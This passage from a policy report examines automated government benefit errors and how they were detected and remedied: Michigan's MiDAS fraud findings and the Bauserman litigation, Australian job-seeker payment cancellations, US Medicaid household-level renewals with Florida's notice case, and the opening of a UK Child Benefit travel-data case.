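| Six months from the seizure | In time | In time | Too late |

The agency argued that an unfair procedure injures people when it occurs, and that any money they lose afterwards is only a consequence. It relied on *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), in which the United States Supreme Court held that students suspended without a fair hearing could recover a token sum of up to one dollar, even if they had deserved the suspension. It also cited a Michigan case in which part-owners of a company could sue its managers before knowing how much the managers' conduct had cost them.

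The justices answered that the constitution forbids the state from *depriving* people of property without due process, so no injury occurs until the state takes something. The students in *Carey* had already lost time at school, but a fraud notice was more like a wrong bill, because the agency could still hold a hearing or drop the debt before collecting the money.

Another reason to reject the agency's rule is that it would have let the agency avoid every claim for damages by waiting six months after a fraud finding before it collected. Under that rule, Bauserman's deadline would have been 3 June 2015, days before the agency took his refunds. Broe's would have been in January 2015, four months before he lost anything.

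The seizure rule also excluded people. Because Bauserman sued on 9 September 2015, the lawsuit could include only people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015. Anyone whose money it had taken during the first 17 months of MiDAS had missed the deadline, unless they had given notice themselves.

### Damages and the settlement

The agency next argued that the claimants could not recover damages, because Michigan's constitution does not mention damages and the unemployment law already provided appeals. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The majority held that people can claim money for a violation of their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. It found that an appeal against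 a benefits decision was not adequate, because the claimants were challenging the way the agency had taken their property. Two of the dissenting justices argued that only the legislature may create a right to damages. The third objected that the majority had replaced the existing legal test when nobody had asked it to.

Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. The settlement administrator was to start mailing notices on 1 February 2023, and claimants had to register by 5 April or risk losing their payment (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval*, 2023). The court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, with payments due by the end of March (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

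About 3,000 people qualified for the $20 million settlement, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. That averages about $6,700 each before any legal costs. A lawyer for the claimants told Bridge Michigan that everyone would receive more than they had lost, with extra money for those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation (*Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*).

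The 3,000 are a small share of the 49,910 people whose findings the agency reviewed, partly because of the cut-off date, but also because the agency had never collected anything in many cases and some findings had been correct. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) confirms that the 2019 ruling reduced the number of people eligible but gives no figure. When he approved the settlement, the judge congratulated the lawyers on full compensation for everyone they could represent "given the limitations" that the Supreme Court had set, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

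Bauserman waited more than nine years from the fraud finding to the payment. The courts took three years and seven months to settle when the deadline began, and another three years and three months to decide whether he could claim damages.

### Decision, loss or discovery

Lawmakers and courts can start a time limit at the decision, at the loss or when the person discovers the wrong. Starting at the decision gives everyone a date already on file. The public body can check a complaint while its staff remember the case, then close the file and budget without fear of old claims. Early complaints can also reveal a faulty rule before it affects more people. These benefits depend on the person receiving the decision and being able to see what is wrong with it.

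If the deadline runs from the loss, nobody has to sue over a threat that may never be carried out. The date of the loss is usually easy to prove, and people tend to notice missing money. But they may not know that the state took it unlawfully. A person who first lost a refund to MiDAS in April 2014 had until October 2014 to give notice. The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, and the 93% error rate became public in December 2016. Until then, the person could easily have taken the seizure for an isolated mistake or a debt they owed.

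Chief Justice Bridget McCormack raised this problem in a separate opinion in 2019. She agreed with the result because Williams had accepted that the six-month limit applied to him, but she doubted that the legislature could impose it so strictly on a constitutional right. In many cases, she wrote, the time could run out "before a victim ever realizes she was harmed". She argued that a law giving gun owners 24 hours to challenge the confiscation of a weapon would be plainly unfair, but that it would be just as unfair to let someone complain after 50 years about a refused permit for a church picnic, when no witnesses or records remained. She did not know where six months fell between these extremes.

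Starting the deadline at discovery would protect people who could not have known of the finding earlier. It would not have helped Williams, who knew of the finding by May 2014, when he appealed against it, 17 months before he joined the suit. Courts would also have to establish what each person knew and when. Cahoo's deleted emails and Pak's opened account show how hard that can be even with five claimants, and a group action may have thousands. The public body could never be sure that an old decision was safe from challenge. Legislatures can limit this uncertainty by combining two periods, for example six months from discovery but no more than five years from the decision.

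Disputes over the deadline have continued in Michigan's courts. Two former law professors sued a state university four months after discovering what they said was fraudulent concealment, but they faced the general one-year limit for claims against the state. The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear their case. In another case that reached the court (2025), the state invoked the same limit against an organisation that sought no damages and wanted only to end a policy for the future.

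Cahoo and three other claimants also sued two of the agency's supervisors in federal court. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled that the supervisors were immune (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*). The judges called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy", but they found that the claimants had had a chance to appeal because the agency took their money months or years after the fraud notices. They also found that no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were unlawful.

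The two groups of claimants needed opposite answers about when they lost their property. Bauserman could sue only if he lost his at the seizure. Cahoo argued that she lost hers when the agency issued the notice, since otherwise the appeal procedure came before the loss and counted in the officials' favour. One judge accepted her view in dissent. The rulings do not contradict each other, because the cases involved different constitutions and different defences, but the long gap between notice and seizure helped Bauserman's claim and defeated Cahoo's.

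The Court of Claims started the time limit when the agency withdrew its finding, a rule the Supreme Court rejected. The rule's advantage over the other starting points is that the date is certain and the person can know that something went wrong. Under this rule, an agency that wanted to close its old files would have to review them. But it could put off the review, and the people it had wrongly accused would go on owing the money.

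## Unlawful payment cancellations in Australia's job-seeker compliance system, 2022–2024

Until April 2022, Australian law required officials to reduce or cancel the unemployment payment of someone who repeatedly missed required tasks without a reasonable excuse. That month Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials could decide whether to do so. But the software kept cancelling payments automatically, 985 times over the next 27 months, without anyone making that decision. Unlike Michigan's automatic fraud findings, which were faulty from the start, this automatic step had matched the law until the law changed. The case also shows unusually clearly what a public body did between learning of an error and stopping it.

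### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

People on JobSeeker, the main Australian unemployment payment, and on some similar payments must meet *mutual obligations*, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The *Targeted Compliance Framework*, introduced in July 2018, sets the penalties for those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on the heavier penalties. Outsourced employment services providers deal with most job seekers and record their failures to meet the obligations.

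A job seeker starts in the Green Zone. If she misses a task without a valid reason, her provider records a demerit and she enters the Warning Zone. After the third demerit, the provider interviews her about whether her requirements are suitable, and after the fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds that she can meet her requirements, she enters the Penalty Zone. The first failure there costs her one week's payment and the second costs two. The third ends the payment, and she must wait four weeks and apply again. Cancellation therefore usually follows the eighth failure, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*. When she returns, she starts again in the Penalty Zone and needs three months without a failure to leave it.

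A suspension is milder because the system puts the payment on hold, and the job seeker receives the withheld money once she makes contact or gives a valid reason. If she does neither within four weeks, she can lose the payment under a separate rule.

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of two reports by the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, JobSeeker paid 715.10 Australian dollars a fortnight to a person with a partner. Someone who went four weeks without it therefore lost at least $1,430. Researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at $978 a fortnight.

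### One word in the law

The government had said the new discretion was meant to avoid penalties that would have no practical effect or would not suit the case. For example, someone might miss a morning appointment but attend later the same day. From 8 April 2022, an official who rejected a person's excuse still had to consider whether cancellation was the right response.

No official did so. A Services Australia officer judged the excuse and recorded the result, and if the officer found no reasonable excuse, the computer cancelled the payment at once. A person therefore took part in every case, but decided only whether there was a reasonable excuse, as the old law had required.

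Services Australia had come close to catching the problem a year earlier. In April 2021 its staff saw a draft of the bill, asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean, and called it "critically important" to meet. Four days later DEWR replied that the bill was intended to support existing processes, not to change them. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pressed the point again. Within DEWR, the policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked. The lawyers, who had not designed the amendment to support automatic decisions, assumed the policy staff understood its implications.

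DEWR argued that nobody had intended a change in practice, and the government's explanatory memorandum supports this. The Ombudsman replied that Parliament had nevertheless enacted a broad discretion. His office acknowledges in its own guidance that Australian courts have not settled whether a program may ever exercise a discretion in place of a person, but in this case neither a program nor an official had exercised the discretion.

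The agencies' checks could not reveal the error either. DEWR tested the software against its business rules, which were equally out of date. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported decisions, but its staff assumed that it supported automatic cancellation. Cancellations were also few, at about 37 a month in a programme with some 700,000 participants.

The people affected also could not easily see that an official had skipped a step. Earlier software faults in the same system suggest that such people seldom complain. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan news outlet, reports that Economic Justice Australia, a national body for legal centres that advise on social security, found that none of the 1,326 people affected by those faults had ever complained. That total matches the Ombudsman's figures for four faults in the Penalty Zone, which affected 1,165, 73 and 88 people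 (he counts two of the faults together).

### Seventeen months undetected, ten months known

In September 2023, external lawyers advising DEWR on another matter pointed out that the cancellations might be unlawful. Detection had taken 17 months, and the response took almost ten more.

DEWR took nearly six weeks to formally ask for advice, and it received a draft in March 2024. During this time its staff met and spoke with advisers, but many weeks, and in one instance several months, passed without real progress. On 4 July 2024 the Secretary, the head of the department, paused the cancellations. The final advice did not arrive until September, so DEWR evidently did not need it to act.

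The Ombudsman left open whether DEWR should have paused cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. But he concluded that it knew enough to pause once it had the draft advice, and that it had apparently passed the risk of a mistake on to job seekers. A rough estimate supports his conclusion. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning, and between 110 and 150 came after the draft. A pause would have meant paying about 37 more people a month, for four weeks each. Even if all of them had deserved to lose the payment, this would have cost a little over $50,000 a month.

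On its website, DEWR gives a later date, saying the doubts about the decisions became clear in July 2024. Counting from then, it responded in a few days. Outsiders could not have known about the preceding ten months until the Ombudsman examined the department's records.

DEWR made no public announcement when it paused the cancellations, but it briefed the Ombudsman on 27 November 2024 and mentioned the pause in a statistical release the next day. In a letter to the minister, the welfare organisation ACOSS (2024) wrote that DEWR had told it up to 1,000 people might have lost payments unlawfully. The Secretary spoke publicly about the problem in February 2025. Earlier that month, Services Australia was still warning a job seeker that another failure could lead to cancellation.

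### 964 people or 1,009

The 985 cancellations affected 964 people, some of them more than once. Some press coverage, including a headline in the Australian technology magazine Information Age, gives 1,009. That figure adds 45 people whose payments the computer cancelled after the July pause, under the separate four-week rule for suspended payments. DEWR did not pause that rule until 24 September 2024. The higher figure therefore combines two different errors and includes only a small part of the second.

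Some of the 964 people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled might have lost them even if an official had considered their circumstances. DEWR decided to compensate only those who would have kept the payment under a lawful decision. Its staff first looked for relevant facts on file that the original decision had ignored. If they found none, or too little to judge, they asked the person about matters such as illness, transport, housing or family violence.

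DEWR first contacted the affected people on 5 June 2025, eleven months after the pause. By 1 December it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received $872,963.80, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). They received an average of about $1,445 each, close to four weeks' payment. People who had also borrowed money or paid late fees had to make another claim. Of the people DEWR had not recommended for compensation, 54 sent further information.

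The Ombudsman judged this process unfair. People had to document their circumstances, in some cases more than three years after the agencies' error, and DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation. DEWR argued that the compensation scheme requires proof of individual loss. But the files were weak evidence of who had suffered a loss. The Ombudsman found that providers had given Services Australia too little information about job seekers, so a file with no mention of illness or homelessness did not show that the person had been well and housed.

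About 24% of the people affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty reading. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the providers' services. Officials skipped the step at which they should have weighed circumstances like these.

### The digital safeguard Parliament had required

The same 2022 Act required DEWR's Secretary to issue a *Digital Protections Framework*, a set of rules to protect people who use digital employment services, but set no deadline. The framework had to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility.

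DEWR drafted the rules and consulted on them in 2022 and 2023. Then a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that had raised unlawful welfare debts. The Secretary postponed the rules to keep them consistent with the government's wider work on automated decisions. The Ombudsman answered that the Secretary could have issued them and revised them later. The Secretary still had not issued them in August 2025, more than three years after the Act.

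DEWR said that many of the protections already existed in practice. The Ombudsman thought the required safeguards could have reduced the risk of the error occurring and continuing. That depends on whether the checks would have included a comparison with the current law, since only that could have caught this error. The draft required quality assurance of automated processes, but DEWR already tested its software. DEWR said it consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the replies in late October.

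### The wider dispute over cancellations

The reconnection rule produced a larger dispute. A person whose payment is on hold has four weeks to reconnect before it is cancelled, counted from the notice telling her what she must do. From December 2020 the software counted from an earlier notice about the missed task, which gave people two days less, according to the Ombudsman. In September 2024 staff noticed the fault while changing the system, and DEWR stopped these cancellations that month. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* indicates that the department also had to fix how reconnection notices were sent.

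An older fault kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. DEWR's IT staff found it in April 2020 but did not release a fix until August 2023. That fix caused another error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. The Saturday Paper reported that ten people had died after wrongful cut-offs linked to the Penalty Zone faults, which are separate from the 964 cases. Services Australia has not established whether the lost payments contributed to the deaths.

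| Error | Began | Found | Stopped | Detection latency | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too long in the Penalty Zone | July 2018 | April 2020 | August–September 2023 | 21 months | About 40 months |
| Four weeks counted from the wrong notice | December 2020 | September 2024 | September 2024 | 45 months | Under a month |
| No use of the new discretion | April 2022 | September 2023 | July 2024 | 17 months | Almost 10 months |

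The top row depends on whose knowledge counts as detection. DEWR's programme staff discovered only in July 2023 that people had received wrong penalties. If that date is used, detection took five years and the response took less than two months.

Estimates of the number of people affected rose. In March 2025 ACOSS said at least 10,000 people might have been unlawfully penalised or had their payments cancelled unlawfully. That September the *Guardian* reported an analysis by Economic Justice Australia that put the number of people whose payments were illegally cancelled at more than 300,000. The Ombudsman cites the *Guardian* report in connection with the four-week rule. The government has maintained that many of these people had found work.

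The two sides are partly answering different questions. A cancellation on the wrong date can be unlawful even if the person had a new job and lost nothing. To find out who lost money, DEWR has to separate people who had left for work from people who missed a notice or gave up, but its compliance records may show only that all of them failed to make contact for four weeks.

DEWR now accepts that its systems did not follow the law on the four-week rule. In June 2026 its new Secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that the repairs would take longer because returning parts of the system to lawful administration was complex, according to Shepparton News. In August Duggan wrote of compensation for people harmed by "unlawful payment cancellations" in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Anyone who lost a payment under the four-week rule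 between 7 December 2020 and 31 December 2025 may be eligible.

These people have to apply for it, whereas DEWR reviewed the cases of the 964 without waiting for claims. Since October 2026, DEWR has been inviting those who appear from its data most likely to qualify, but an invitation does not guarantee payment. If they come forward at the same low rate as the 1,326 people in the earlier cases, many will receive nothing.

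DEWR had meanwhile paused other penalties as its doubts about the system grew. Deloitte reviewed the system for DEWR and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. The review later needed correction because AI had introduced errors. In December 2025 the government announced $44 million, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed cancellations under the four-week rule and suspensions for refusing work. The Australian Greens had objected to the plan in August in *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026). DEWR expects to resume cancellations for repeated failures in early 2027, with an official considering each person's circumstances first.

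## Automatic Medicaid renewals in the United States, 2023

In April 2023, American states began ending people's Medicaid coverage again after a three-year pause. Within months, computers in more than half of the states had dropped several hundred thousand people, many of them children, even though the states already held data showing that they still qualified. The software tested each household as a unit, while federal rules require a separate test for each person. Many states had misunderstood this rule, which had not changed, whereas in Australia the software had fallen behind a change in the law.

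Medicaid covers about 67 million people. Each state runs its own programme and computer system, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, checks that the states follow federal rules. A state normally has to check once a year whether each member still qualifies, which is called a renewal. During the pandemic, Congress paid states extra to keep everyone enrolled. Membership grew from 63.8 million in February 2020 to 86.2 million three years later, according to *Federal Oversight of State Eligibility Redeterminations Should Reflect Lessons Learned after COVID-19* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Idaho, New Hampshire, Oklahoma and South Dakota started dropping people in April 2023, and Oregon waited until October. States eventually completed 89 million renewals and dropped about 27 million people, GAO later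 reported.

A renewal begins with an automatic check of data the state already has, such as wage records. If the data show that a member still qualifies, the state renews their coverage without asking for anything. Otherwise it sends them a form. The automatic check is meant to keep people from losing coverage over paperwork.

### One family, tested in two ways

CMS explained the error to the states in a letter of 30 August 2023, *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level*, and attached worked examples. In one, Maria, aged 35, lives with her son John, aged 4. Their income is 200% of the federal poverty level, which depends on household size. Their state covers adults up to 133% of that level and children up to 210%. States normally set a higher limit for children, and the median across the states is 255%.

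| Step | Each person tested, as the rules require | Household tested as a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Computer checks the income data | John passes (200% is below 210%). Maria doesn't (200% is above 133%) | The household fails because Maria fails |
| State responds | It renews John's cover and sends a form about Maria | It sends a form about both |
| Maria does not return the form | Maria loses her cover and John keeps his | Both lose their cover |

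The form could have given the state almost no information it needed about John. If Maria had returned it and confirmed the income, he would have kept his coverage based on the figure the computer already had. If the form had shown an income of 230% of the federal poverty level, he would have moved to the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), which covers children up to 250% in this state.

Maria also has little reason to return it. She may know that she earns too much for Medicaid but not realise that John's cover depends on her answer. The faulty test therefore probably did the most harm in families where the parent knew she no longer qualified.

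Adults could lose cover in the same way. In another of CMS's examples, Martin, Tina and their daughter Susie have an income of 90% of the poverty level, low enough for all three to qualify, but the state needs another document about Martin. If he doesn't send it, a state that tests the household as a whole ends Tina and Susie's cover too. In New York, about 41,000 of the 70,000 people wrongly dropped were children, according to Lieb (2023), in *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people*, an Associated Press report. None of the 4,800 people wrongly dropped in Massachusetts were children.

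### Why nobody had noticed

State officials knew how their software worked but did not realise that it broke federal rules. Illinois officials told GAO that they had not understood federal guidance to require a test for each person, so they had programmed the system to test households. "It was never clear that this was against the rule," said Cindy Beane, who ran West Virginia's programme and was president of the national association of Medicaid directors. CMS pointed out that the regulations require a decision for "each individual" and forbid states to ask for information they don't need, but it had not known how the software worked. There had been a similar gap in knowledge between the policy staff and the lawyers in Australia's employment department.

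In March 2023, shortly before renewals restarted, CMS found 35 states breaking at least one renewal rule, according to *State Compliance with Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements by December 31, 2026* (Tsai, 2024), a bulletin by the CMS official responsible for Medicaid. CMS did not find the household error. Its officials later told GAO that some states had wrongly believed their systems complied, and asking a state whether it follows a rule cannot expose a mistake the state does not know it is making. The pandemic pause had also hidden the error, because for three years people kept their coverage whatever the software concluded.

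The error was also hard for the families to detect, because a notice that gave an unreturned form as the reason for ending coverage would have been accurate. To object, a parent would have had to know that the state had no right to ask for the form.

The early figures caused concern. By 19 July 2023, states had dropped at least 3 million people, 74% of them for procedural reasons such as an incomplete form or an old address, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS urges states to abide by Medicaid renewal requirements*. But the figures could not distinguish people who had failed to answer a necessary question from people who should never have been asked. They also arrived slowly. In early August, CMS was writing to states about their May data, Kozminski (2023) reported for a hospital association in *CMS Sends Letters to States on Medicaid Renewal Data*.

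### From notice to repair

CMS sent its letter of 30 August five months after the first states could drop people. It did not explain in the letter how it had learned of the error, so the actual delay in detecting it may be a little shorter. The delay could also be much longer if counted from the day each state wrote its software, since Beane said that states would have changed their practice "a long time ago" had they known.

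CMS gave the states two weeks to report whether they had the problem. States that had it were required to stop dropping the people at risk and to restore coverage for everyone affected, backdated to the day it ended. They could not ask these people for evidence that they had qualified in the meantime. Australia's department, by contrast, asked people to document their circumstances from years earlier. A state that could not quickly work out which members of a household it had wrongly dropped had to restore the whole household. CMS accepted that some people who no longer qualified would regain coverage for a while.

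On 21 September, CMS announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that 30 states had reported the error and that nearly 500,000 people would regain their cover. (Lieb counts 29 states and the District of Columbia.) GAO later reported that about 420,000 people had lost cover in 28 states, and that a 29th state had corrected its system before dropping anyone. In September, Nevada and Pennsylvania had each estimated that more than 100,000 people might have lost cover, and New York had reported 70,000. Since only two states restored cover to more than 50,000 people, at least one of those three figures must have fallen considerably.

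The household error accounted for 420,000, or roughly 6%, of the more than 7 million people states had dropped from Medicaid by the September announcement. All 420,000 had their coverage back by January 2024, about nine months after the first terminations and less than five months after the letter.

States acted quickly partly because, until the end of 2023, they received extra federal funds only if they followed the renewal rules, and CMS threatened to withhold the money. Changing the software took longer, so CMS also let states check affected households by hand, suspend renewals or extend coverage by up to twelve months in the meantime. New York restored coverage to its 70,000 people for another twelve months and had staff review households manually until contractors could change the system. In April 2024, some states were still checking individuals' eligibility by hand. CMS has given all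 states until 31 December 2026 to comply with every existing renewal rule.

Faulty systems made errors in the other direction too. A defect in California's kept about 175,000 people enrolled who should have left.

GAO recommended that CMS document and adopt the oversight methods it had learned from these problems, and GAO recorded in January 2026 that CMS had done so. CMS now reviews states' renewal data as part of its regular monitoring.

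### Florida's new mothers

A 2021 Florida law gives women twelve months of Medicaid after a birth, but the state's computer system ended some women's coverage early. *Florida moms abruptly lost postpartum health coverage* (Chang and Liss, 2024) reports a state employee's testimony that officials learned of the error in April 2023, the month Florida restarted renewals. A manager at Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the system, testified that the firm had fixed the error by April or May 2024. Officials therefore knew of the error almost as soon as it could do harm, but continued renewals for about a year before it was fixed. The department said its staff corrected cases by hand until the update was ready, which could help only the women whose cases they had identified.

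Mandi Rokx gave birth in February 2024. In mid-May the state wrote to say that her coverage and her daughter's would end on 31 May because she had not completed her renewal. She said she had sent everything the state asked for. Under the 2021 law, her own coverage should have run until February 2025. If the repair was already in place, either it did not work for her or something else went wrong.

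The number of women who wrongly lost coverage is unknown. The state estimated that it had removed 19,802 women from pregnancy coverage by March 2024, but some of them may no longer have qualified. The estimate also leaves out anyone removed over paperwork, the reason the state gave Rokx. Texas had a similar fault. GAO reports that about 100,000 eligible people there lost coverage because of system errors, one of which miscalculated how long coverage lasted after a birth. CMS investigated after outside groups alerted it.

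The Florida fault became public through a lawsuit about the state's letters. In August 2023 Chianne D., the mother of a toddler with cystic fibrosis, and other members sued on behalf of people Florida had dropped for earning too much. They argued that the letters did not explain the decisions well enough for people to challenge them. After a trial in mid-2024, Judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled for them on 6 January 2026. She found that the letters "border on the incomprehensible", according to Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026). *Case Explainer*, their summary of the case, was written by lawyers from one of the organisations that brought it.

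Florida argued that the law presumes people know the eligibility rules, and that they could ask a call centre or a local office for details. The judge found that the call centre blocked 54% of calls, often kept callers waiting for over an hour and gave false information. The state also argued that the mothers who testified were four cases out of four million. She replied that "a significant risk of error exists throughout the process". As in Michigan and England, the number of people who came forward was a poor guide to the number of errors.

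One of the four, Jennifer V., has seven children. The department apparently left out some family members when it calculated her household size, which lowered the income limit, and her one-year-old lost coverage. The letter did not give the household size the department had used, and she learned of the likely mistake only after she found a lawyer. The department then made the same mistake again, and the second letter was no clearer.

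Under the ruling, letters must identify who is losing coverage and give the household size, the income counted, the income limit, the person's eligibility category and any change to it. A mother could then notice that the state had the wrong household size. A woman who had recently given birth could see that the state had moved her out of the pregnancy group, though she would still need to know that this was a mistake. The ruling concerned letters about income, so it would not have changed the one Rokx received, which gave an unfinished renewal as the reason.

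The judge barred Florida from ending coverage because of income, for the groups in the case, until it corrected the letters. The state appealed and asked for the order to be suspended. In its *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (State of Florida, 2026), the state pointed out that for 35 years it had used the same mainframe system to decide eligibility and write the letters. The appeals court refused to suspend the order. Florida then had until 1 May to send corrected letters to affected people who still had no coverage or reinstate them, according to *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (Florida Health Justice Project, 2026), a press release by the plaintiffs' lawyers. In July, Venkatasubban reported in *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (2026) that the state had fixed the letters within months of saying it could not.

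According to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*, the appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026, more than three years after the complaint, and the order remains in force. By then Florida had dropped nearly 2 million people from Medicaid during its review, though many of them no longer qualified.

### What backdated cover cannot restore

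Backdating coverage works well for a person who received treatment and owes money for it. Medicaid can pay the hospital's bill for a month in which the patient had no coverage, leaving the patient and the hospital roughly where they would have been. Backdating cannot provide treatment that the person put off or that a clinic refused to give without insurance.

DiJuana Davis, a mother of five in Nashville, needed iron infusions for chronic anaemia. In 2019 she booked two operations, one to prevent pregnancy and one to reduce the blood loss that was making the anaemia worse. Then Tennessee moved its Medicaid records to a new system, also built by Deloitte. The system merged her family's record with another family's and filled in an address where she had never lived. The state sent her paperwork there, her cover ended, and the hospital cancelled both operations. KFF Health News' *Medicaid for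 Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems* describes her testimony. She regained cover after nearly two months, but became pregnant before she could book again. In June 2020 she developed pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication, and her son was born prematurely.

In the English breast screening case, doctors could often only guess whether a missed scan would have changed anything. The link between the error and the harm is clearer here, because the first operation would very probably have prevented the pregnancy, which no payment to the hospital could undo.

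A Tennessee official blamed Davis's loss of coverage on faults in transferring records and a worker's typing error in 2017, and called the problems isolated. Davis and others had sued the state in 2020, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had violated federal law and the Constitution. In July 2026, KFF Health News still reported that ruling as the result.

Other harms were less visible. Rokx paid for her baby's check-ups herself, then took the baby to a charity's free monthly health fair. The Florida plaintiffs included children who had missed vaccinations and routine check-ups, and a chronically ill child whose health had suffered, according to George Washington University's *Chianne D v. Weida*. A doctor can give a missed vaccination later, but the child is unprotected until then.

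New York dropped 70,000 people from coverage in June, July and August 2023 and could not begin restoring them until 22 September. Even if the state restored her that day, a child who lost coverage at the start of June went without it for nearly four months.

It is hard to estimate how much care people missed nationwide. GAO cites federal research showing that interruptions in Medicaid lead to worse health and higher costs. But interruptions have many causes, including income increases that make people ineligible, so this research does not isolate the effect of wrongful loss. In KFF's survey, nearly a quarter of the adults who had lost Medicaid were uninsured at the time, but that figure includes both people who still qualified for Medicaid and people who did not.

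### Work checks and shorter backdating from 2027

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law passed in July 2025, will increase the number of decisions these systems make. By 1 January 2027, states must require most adults in the group that gained Medicaid under the 2010 health reform to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service. Disabled people and parents of young children are among those exempt. States must also renew this group's coverage every six months instead of twelve. If the error rate per renewal stays the same, this will double the number of renewal errors for the group.

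The states' usual data sources do not contain the information needed to apply the work rule. The law accepts monthly earnings of $580, or 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, in place of proof of hours, but employers generally report wages by the quarter. If a report for April through June shows $1,800, the worker may have earned $600 each month and met the requirement three times, or earned it all in June and met it once. Dividing the total by three, much as Michigan's fraud system divided wages by 13, would pass the worker for all three months in either case. It would also fail someone who earned $1,000 in June and nothing in April or May, even for June. A state that does not average wages must ask people for payslips, and some of them will not answer.

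The exemptions depend on a record of why each person qualifies. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* (July 2026) describes the case of Marie Noon, a former bank manager with a rare form of arthritis, who applied for Medicaid in August 2025. Michigan's system refused her. According to her lawyer, it applied the wrong income formula because it had not registered her as disabled, although the state had the information. The state did not approve her until January 2026, and in the meantime she paid cash for her medicines and agreed with her doctor to make fewer visits. Michigan said it knew of no widespread problem with disability cases, and Deloitte said it had found no faults that routinely caused such refusals.

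Until now, a person in the wrong category could often keep full coverage if her income was low enough for either category. From 2027, a disabled woman whom the system lists as an ordinary low-income adult may have to prove that she works. An error that had no effect for years could then end her coverage.

States must make these changes while some are still correcting the old faults. The deadline for complying with existing renewal rules falls one day before the deadline for the work requirements. Pamela Herd, a University of Michigan professor who studies bureaucratic obstacles to benefits, told KFF Health News that the systems would be "really, really strained".

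The same law makes some losses harder to reverse. Medicaid has been able to pay an applicant's bills from up to three months before the month of the application, if she would have qualified then. For applications from January 2027, the law cuts this limit to one month for adults in the 2010 group and two months for most others.

Suppose that John loses his coverage by mistake on 31 August 2027, and Maria finds out at the doctor's in December. It is too late for her to return the form within the 90 days allowed and have the state reconsider his case, so she submits a new application. Medicaid could have paid his bills from September, October and November under the old rule, but it can pay only those from October and November under the new one. For an adult in the 2010 group in the same situation, it could pay only November's.

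If the state recognises its mistake, it can restore John's coverage to the day it ended, as CMS required in 2023. But Maria may not know about the mistake, and the state may treat her application like any other. The shorter period will most harm people who correct an error by applying again and never learn that the state owed them more coverage.

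## Child Benefit stopped on airline travel data, United Kingdom 2025

Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped Child Benefit for 23,794 families because airline records suggested they had left the country. About 14,400 of them were still entitled to it. HMRC had tested the scheme the year before, then removed its main safeguard and expanded it. Officials learned of the problem about ten weeks after the expansion began, whereas it took well over a year for anyone who could act to learn of the errors in English breast screening and Australian unemployment payments.

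### How a missing flight became an emigration

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 the rate is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants must normally live in the United Kingdom and tell HMRC if they move abroad. HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years if parents emigrate without reporting it. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC recognised in 2021 that travel records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry, might reveal such cases.

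HMRC sends the Home Office claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office compares them with its travel records and tells HMRC which claimants appear to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Trips are usually limited to eight weeks, although according to the BBC's *Crackdown on child benefit claims from abroad after £17m saved*, claimants may stay away for 12 weeks for medical treatment or after a family death.

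The travel records are mostly passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so they show who intended to fly. Britain does not collect border-control data when people leave, and its data on arrivals are not on the Home Office's data-sharing systems. The computer therefore counts an outward journey with no recorded return as an absence, which grows longer every day until a return appears in the records.

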